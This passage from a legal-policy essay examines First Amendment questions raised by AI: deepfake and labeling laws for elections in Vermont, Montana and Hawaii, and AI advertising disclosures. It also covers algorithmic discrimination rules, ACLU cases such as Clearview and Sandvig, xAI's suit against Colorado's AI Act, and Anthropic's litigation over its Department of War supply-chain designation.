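S.23 had an exception for satire and parody, but Schilling called it unworkably vague because people disagree about what counts. Courts already decide what is parody in defamation and copyright cases, but under an election law an official may have to decide in the middle of a campaign, and the speaker may take the video down rather than wait for a decision.

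He also warned that "synthetic media" covered anything created or manipulated with "digital technology", which would include a photo edited in Photoshop. This is a fair criticism, but a broad definition can cover deceptive edits made without AI. In 2019 someone slowed down a real video of Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk, and one Facebook post of it was shared 91,000 times. A law limited to generative AI would miss that video, but a law that covers it needs some other way to exclude routine retouching.

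Finally, the bill let candidates ask a court to stop the speech, which a politician could have used to silence a critic shortly before a vote. Schilling suggested a narrower law against intentional lies about the time, place and legal consequences of voting. That law would be slightly broader than the rule the ACLU of Georgia accepts, but it might not cover the fake Biden calls either.

### What became of S.23

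The bill passed anyway. In January 2026 the legislature's lawyer, Rik Sehgal, gave lawmakers a copy of the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California that struck down California's law. Governor Phil Scott signed S.23 on March 5, and it became Act 75.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026) requires a disclosure on "deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media" published within 90 days of an election. The term covers media that a reasonable person would take as a realistic representation of a candidate and that injures the candidate's reputation. It also covers realistic depictions of anyone meant to "unduly influence" an election with materially false information. The advocacy group VPIRG describes the requirement more broadly in *S.23, An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections*, saying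 that any campaign media with AI-generated images, audio or video needs a disclosure. The act kept its exception for satire.

Within about three months, the state was investigating Hank Poitras, a satirist who posts as "Planet Hank". He had published an AI video in which a Republican candidate scoops up Representative Becca Balint, a Democrat, with a backhoe and drops her into a dumpster. According to Seven Days, the office of Attorney General Charity Clark sent him a civil investigative demand on June 12, which compels the recipient to hand over documents. Poitras sued. He argued that nobody could think the scene was real and that Clark, also a Democrat, had political motives, according to News From The States' *Content creator Planet Hank sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe*. A federal judge blocked the investigation in September.

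Schilling had worried mainly about lawsuits by candidates, and here the pressure came from a prosecutor, but the episode supports his point about vagueness. If the officials who enforce the law don't see a congresswoman in a dumpster as obvious satire, the exception gives little reassurance to people who make subtler jokes.

### Labels in advertising

The testimony accepts that the government may compel factual disclosures in commercial speech, such as advertising and product packaging. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that information. Such a disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate aim such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

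States can probably require some AI labels. New York now requires advertisers to disclose when AI-generated people take the place of actors, according to the Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). A skin cream company that shows a flawless synthetic face is selling a product, and a label saying that the face isn't a real person's would be factual. A state could probably also require a label on an AI-written customer testimonial or an AI-generated picture of a hotel room.

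The exception doesn't cover everything people sell. Schilling said the government ordinarily can't require disclosures on art, commentary, music or publications, so a state would have trouble requiring a label on an AI-assisted novel, even one sold in bookshops. Campaign ads fall outside the exception because their purpose is to win votes. Even an appeal for money isn't automatically commercial speech, since the fundraisers in *Riley* received full protection.

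### Watermarks, machine notices and sponsors' names

People often discuss labels on political messages together with three other duties that raise different problems.

A watermark is a signal that a developer builds into its system's output, often one that only software can detect. The person who posts a watermarked image does not have to say anything, and the audience may never notice the signal, so the compelled speech argument is weaker. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a watermark that records the user's account, and not just that AI made the image, could expose an anonymous critic.

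The GUARD Act would require chatbots to give a machine-identity notice, which tells users that they are talking to software. When a company sells access to the chatbot, the notice resembles a factual statement on a product's packaging, so it is relatively easy to defend. A notice on an automated account that argues about politics would be harder to defend, because the state would be attaching a statement to somebody's political message.

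A sponsor's name identifies who paid for an advertisement, whether or not anyone used AI to make it. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld this kind of disclosure even as it freed corporations to spend money on elections.

In its testimony, the ACLU of Vermont opposed the political label and acknowledged that courts have upheld sponsor disclosures. It did not discuss watermarks or machine-identity notices, and the ACLU's national office does not appear to have taken a formal position on a law requiring either.

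### The voter's right to know

The Campaign Legal Center (2025) also defended labels in its brief supporting California's law. It argued that the Supreme Court has long recognized an interest in an informed electorate, and that this interest justifies both disclaimers and bans on fraudulent deepfakes. It added that state and local candidates, who have less money, are often in a worse position than presidential candidates when a fake appears.

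This sounds like the right to listen, which normally protects people from a government that comes between them and a willing speaker but doesn't usually let them demand information from an unwilling one. The Campaign Legal Center therefore needs to show that the state's interest in informing voters is strong enough to justify compelling disclosure. Courts have agreed that it is strong enough to require sponsors' names.

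The group also endorsed a federal bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced in 2024. As the Campaign Legal Center describes it, the bill would have required a disclaimer on television spots, phone calls, digital ads and other public communications "substantially generated" by AI, and let the Federal Election Commission fine violators. It excluded minor changes such as cropping and color correction. These limits answer Schilling's complaint about photo editing and much of his complaint about private posts, but the disclaimer would still have been about how the ad was made. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

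A more practical objection is that the people who most need to label their work won't do it. Steve Kramer, who paid $150 for the fake Biden audio, wanted voters to think it was real. John Mark Dougan, an American whom Russian military intelligence reportedly paid to make deepfakes about Kamala Harris's campaign in 2024, wanted the same for his fakes. A label on either man's work would have defeated its purpose. And if voters come to expect labels on fakes, they may trust an unlabeled fake more.

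Supporters can reply that criminals also ignore fraud laws, and that a missing label is easier to prove than an intent to deceive. That is true of a domestic campaign with an address and a bank account, which may well comply, but a label requirement does little about anonymous or foreign forgers. It would therefore mostly affect people willing to identify themselves, many of whom aren't trying to fool anyone. In *AI Political Ads Are Proliferating in Vermont, but Are Clearly Fakes*, Flanders (October 2026) found that candidates were using AI to make ads cheaply but had not tried to pass the images off as real.

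### The ruling against Montana's law

The mailers in the Montana dispute were less obviously a joke than the dumpster video. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator who coordinates advertising for the political committee Accountability in State Government, sent them during the 2026 primaries to attack three candidates. Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* reports that they contained digital additions, including a pride flag and a pronoun button. The candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus.

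Montana's law, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on certain AI-generated ads within 60 days of an election. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), the law applies when the ad depicts a candidate or party and its maker intends to damage their reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". Bartel and his committee sued in May 2026, arguing that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and compelled them to recite a government script. Their lawyers also said the mailers weren't fakes.

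The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI), which represented Bartel and had also represented Kohls in California, says that Gallus conceded in August, the day before a hearing, that the mailers were protected satire. The case continued despite the concession. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Judge Susan Watters found Bartel still had good reason to fear enforcement, given the complaints and Gallus's earlier actions.

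On September 16 Watters ruled that the law probably violates the First Amendment. One problem was viewpoint discrimination, which Manney (2026) emphasizes in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary for the conservative site PJ Media. As worded, the law required a label on an altered photo if its maker meant to damage a candidate's reputation, but required one on a flattering photo only if its maker meant to deceive. Flavin reports that Watters also objected to the exemption for satire because it made officials form subjective judgments about protected speech.

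Her second objection is difficult for legislators to resolve, because a law without an exemption for satire forces comedians to spoil their jokes, while an exemption requires somebody to decide what satire is. The complaint also attacked the law's exemption for news coverage: "Institutional media may traffic in deepfakes; independent political speakers may not". The ACLU of Georgia had asked for an exemption for news organizations in that state's bill, so a change that one free speech advocate requests may give another a reason to sue.

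Watters's order is preliminary and stops Gallus and the attorney general from enforcing the law only against Bartel and his committee, so other people in Montana still have to follow it. Some reports say she struck the law down, but she did not. The ACLU does not appear to have taken part in the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports a broader ruling from January, in which Judge Shanlyn Park held a similar Hawaii disclaimer law unconstitutional in a suit by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

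A state could avoid the viewpoint problem by requiring the same short notice on every paid ad that uses a synthetic likeness of a candidate, whether the ad supports or attacks them. The law would also cover a candidate who uses AI to depict himself in front of a larger crowd. Neither the Montana nor the Hawaii law was that neutral. Even under a neutral law, the notice would be compelled speech about how someone made a political message.

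## Regulating what algorithms do to people

Organizations also use AI to sort people. Employers use it to rank job applicants, landlords to screen tenants, lenders to set loan terms, and police to identify faces in photographs. The ACLU, which opposes many deepfake and labeling laws, usually wants more regulation of these uses.

The ACLU has also challenged private companies. In 2018 the ACLU, a union and an employment law firm filed federal discrimination charges against Facebook and ten employers over job ads that the site showed to men but not to women. Facebook settled the next year and agreed to stop letting advertisers of jobs, housing and credit target people by age, gender or ZIP code. In 2025 the ACLU helped a deaf Indigenous woman file a complaint against her employer, Intuit, and against HireVue, which supplied the automated video interview she took for a promotion. She says that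 Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and that the feedback she got after being rejected included advice to practice "active listening." HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment.

The ACLU also represented Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 after software wrongly matched his face to a shoplifter's. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Rules like this one raise no free speech problem because a police department has no First Amendment right to use software, but rules for private companies can raise difficult First Amendment questions.

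### The fight over state AI laws

States have written most of the American rules on automated decisions, so the ACLU has fought federal attempts to block state regulation. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a budget bill that tied states' broadband funding to their acceptance of a moratorium on state AI regulation. Venzke (2025), a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, warned senators in a letter that the moratorium would undermine state protections against discriminatory AI in housing, credit, education and employment. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

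The letter also complained that states would lose the power to address deepfakes and chatbots. This complaint is compatible with the ACLU's objections to many of the deepfake laws states have passed. A moratorium would block a narrow law against lies about polling dates along with a broad ban on unflattering videos, whereas a First Amendment challenge can strike down the broad ban and leave the narrow law in place.

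The ACLU also opposed the executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order sets up a task force to sue states and tells the Commerce Department to list laws that may conflict with the administration's goals or with the First Amendment, according to EPI's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. It singles out Colorado's AI Act but does not itself override any state law (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*). The administration was therefore preparing to challenge laws on algorithmic discrimination on free speech grounds, the same grounds on which the ACLU opposed deepfake laws.

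In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would largely stop states from regulating AI developers. The ACLU objected that most efforts to protect people from AI had come from governors and state legislatures, not from Congress or the president.

### Speech and conduct

The ACLU can defend AI-generated speech and still support these laws if using AI to say something is legally different from using it to do something. The ACLU does not appear to have made this whole argument in one place, but its filings contain most of it.

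The argument starts from a premise in the ACLU's 2023 letter on campaign ads, that people who use AI to communicate are speaking. Its second premise is that a company is acting, not speaking, when it uses AI to decide who gets a job or to identify a face in a picture. The ACLU has argued this about faces. Extending it to jobs and loans is a modest reconstruction of the ACLU's position, since the ACLU already treats such decisions as ordinary discrimination. If the decision is conduct, a law regulating it burdens speech only incidentally and should face intermediate scrutiny at most, as the ACLU has also argued about faces. Privacy and equal access to work both seem important enough to pass that test.

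In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring will force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only," but is still a law about hiring. Likewise, an employer can't reject women and then claim constitutional protection because the rejection letters consist of words, and that shouldn't change if software chose who would get the letters.

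### *ACLU v. Clearview AI*

Clearview AI tested this argument. The company copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites and turned the faces into faceprints, measurements that software can compare. A customer, usually a police department, uploads a picture of a stranger and gets matching pictures with links to the pages they came from.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. The ACLU and its Illinois affiliate sued Clearview under the act in state court in May 2020, together with groups that serve survivors of sexual violence, immigrants and sex workers. People in these groups have particular reason to fear that a stranger with a camera could identify them.

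Clearview replied that it was gathering public information, analyzing it and publishing the results, much as a search engine does. It had a good precedent in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of doctors' prescribing records and said that creating and sharing information is speech. Under Clearview's theory, a faceprint is information the company learned from a public photograph.

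The ACLU answered that the Illinois law only barred Clearview from capturing faceprints without consent. The company could still collect the photographs and say who it thought was in them. This is a sensible place to draw the line. A reporter may describe a coffee cup that a politician leaves on a table, but a law against secretly testing the cup for DNA would not regulate reporting, even if the test produced interesting information.

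In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case. She treated faceprinting as a mixture of speech and conduct rather than pure conduct, found that the law did not depend on the content of anyone's message, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law met that standard because requiring consent restricted Clearview no more than necessary to protect people's privacy. EFF had urged this approach in its own brief. The ACLU got the result it wanted, but the ruling suggests that other companies will be able to claim some First Amendment protection for what their software works out about people.

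The parties settled in May 2022, before any appeals court could consider the question. Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals nationwide, and to stop selling access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. It admitted no wrongdoing. Federal agencies and police in other states could remain customers, so the settlement did little to limit the kind of police use of face recognition that led to Williams's arrest.

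### *Sandvig v. Barr*

A few years earlier, the ACLU defended people who collect data from websites. Civil rights groups have long tested landlords by sending Black and white applicants to ask about the same apartment. Christian Sandvig and three other academics wanted to test websites similarly. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to create fictitious profiles on job sites and see whether the sites' algorithms ranked them differently by race or gender.

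The sites' terms of service forbade fake profiles, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer, so the researchers feared that breaking the terms could be a crime. The ACLU sued the government on their behalf in 2016, arguing that the First Amendment protects this kind of research. In 2018 Judge John Bates let Mislove and Wilson's free speech claim go ahead. In 2020 he ruled that breaking a site's terms of service is not enough to violate the act. That left the researchers free to do their work, and he dismissed the case without deciding the First Amendment question.

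Clearview had also collected material from websites that objected, but the ACLU's claim against it concerned faceprints, not the copying of web pages. Mislove and Wilson did not need anyone's biometric data, so the ACLU could defend their data collection and oppose Clearview's faceprinting without contradicting itself. The two positions would conflict if researchers wanted to audit a face recognition system by making faceprints of strangers, because a privacy law could then prevent them from finding out whether the system discriminates.

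### Scores as opinions

A company that sells scores has a better free speech argument than an employer that uses them. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma held that Google's ranking of a website was a protected opinion. A tenant-screening firm could argue that its score of 62 out of 100 for an applicant is also a protected opinion.

That would not protect a landlord who acts on the score, because refusing someone an apartment is conduct, whatever the landlord relied on. The screening firm's position is less certain, but *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973) counts against it. The Supreme Court let the city stop a newspaper from listing jobs in separate columns for men and women, even though the newspaper had chosen the layout, because the columns aided illegal hiring discrimination. A score sold to landlords for screening applicants is at least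 as closely connected to the landlord's decision as the columns were to the employer's. A magazine's ranking of colleges lacks that close connection to a decision, and a law requiring the magazine to change its ranking would raise a much more serious problem.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act

Discrimination law often applies to results, regardless of intent. If a hiring program advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 60 percent of the men's. Federal guidelines have long treated anything below 80 percent as a warning sign. The developer might fix the disparity by removing employment gaps as an input or by retraining the model. Either fix changes the program's output, and a developer that regards that output as its speech can object that the state is rewriting it.

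xAI, which later challenged Minnesota's nudification law, made that objection in April 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act," and that the law would force it to alter its training data and the standing instructions it gives its models. According to the complaint, developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," a passage that Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes. xAI also argues that the act burdens its users' speech, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*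 notes.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, but on different grounds. It argues that the act violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in results between groups but exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

xAI's free speech claim is weak if a bank is using a model to approve loans. The bank doesn't publish the model's verdict to contribute to a debate, and a state that asks for fair lending is not asking anybody to profess a view about fairness. The claim is stronger for a general model like xAI's Grok, which may screen résumés for one customer and discuss affirmative action with another. If the only way to make the screening fair were to retrain the whole model, the change could also affect its political conversations. A state could reduce this problem by putting the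 main duty on the employer or bank that uses the model, or by letting the developer meet its duty with a separate version for screening.

xAI also has a useful precedent from Colorado itself. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a web designer did not want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, which state discrimination law would have required. The ACLU supported Colorado and argued that the law regulated the conduct of selling to the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the state, six to three, because the websites were the designer's own expression. The speech-conduct distinction is therefore least reliable when the product is itself expressive, and courts have not decided whether a language model is. A loan approval still looks very unlike a wedding website.

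The case stopped before the judge ruled on any of these claims. The court put enforcement on hold at the parties' joint request, and xAI is to file again within 28 days after Colorado adopts rules under the act or replaces it, HR Dive reports. The ACLU does not appear to have taken a position on the suit.

### Audits and impact reports

Proving that an algorithm discriminates is hard without information from the company that runs it, so these laws often require reports. Under Colorado's act, businesses that use high-risk systems must complete annual impact assessments, and developers must tell the public and the attorney general how they evaluate and reduce discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

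A duty to report compels speech, and the exception for factual commercial disclosures may not cover every required report. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges objected that this made companies give opinions about the harm speech might do. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided weeks later, the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

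Reports on hiring software can avoid much of this difficulty if they contain only numbers. Large American employers have reported the race and sex of their workers to the federal government since the 1960s. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit and publish a summary of the results, including selection rates like those in the example above. A selection rate is a fact about what a company did, but requiring the company to explain which differences are unjust, and what it intends to do about them, comes closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected. Regulators may want that explanation, since the cause of a difference is hard to tell from a ratio alone, but they could investigate and reach their own conclusions.

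### The ACLU's brief for Anthropic

When the ACLU supported Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, it could defend both free speech and limits on algorithms. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what is now called the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. He used two statutes whose challenges must be filed in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C.

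The ACLU and CDT filed a brief in Washington that month, mostly about surveillance. They explain that agencies buy Americans' location records and browsing data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into detailed accounts of people's movements, religion, health and politics. They argue that "all lawful uses" is a poor safeguard because the government has interpreted the law too broadly before. For years it collected records of nearly every American phone call under a statute that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation.

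The free speech argument takes up about two pages at the end of the brief and rests entirely on Anthropic's public advocacy. The brief describes the company's statements about surveillance as a critical contribution to public debate and concludes that the government may not punish Anthropic for them. It does not argue that Claude's output is speech, or that designing Claude is. The eight court decisions it cites are all about searches and surveillance. The brief is therefore consistent with treating a company's criticism of the government as speech and the government's use of AI to monitor people as conduct.

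The ACLU and CDT did not endorse all of Anthropic's position. They noted reports that the company had not objected to its tools being used on information collected under a foreign intelligence law that also sweeps in Americans' messages.

### Two courts on the Anthropic dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, as Fortune (2026) reported. On August 27, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including its free speech claim. On that claim, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without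 the speech.

The government argued that it would have acted regardless of Anthropic's speech, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and officials acted only after it turned down the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Officials had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the ACLU had represented the National Rifle Association, to support the point that a government cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a critic's business relationships.

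The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed. In April it refused to suspend the designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. On September 25 it ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy is protected but held that the department had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson's dissent addressed only the meaning of "supply chain risk," not free speech, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

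The majority used a version of the distinction the ACLU had used against Clearview. Turning down a contract is conduct, even if a company announces noble reasons for it. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had made this point in March, while acknowledging that Anthropic might argue it was being forced to create expression, as the web designer in *303 Creative* had. But classifying the refusal as conduct doesn't settle a retaliation claim, because officials can use a contract dispute as a pretext for punishing a critic.

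Lin had stronger evidence of pretext, partly because she was reviewing broader measures. Hegseth had also announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and a disagreement over one contract term does not explain that. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the decision to remove Claude from the department's own supply chain, which looks more like a customer's choice.

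Neither court decided whether Claude is speech. Lin also left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected, as EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive branch since 2018.
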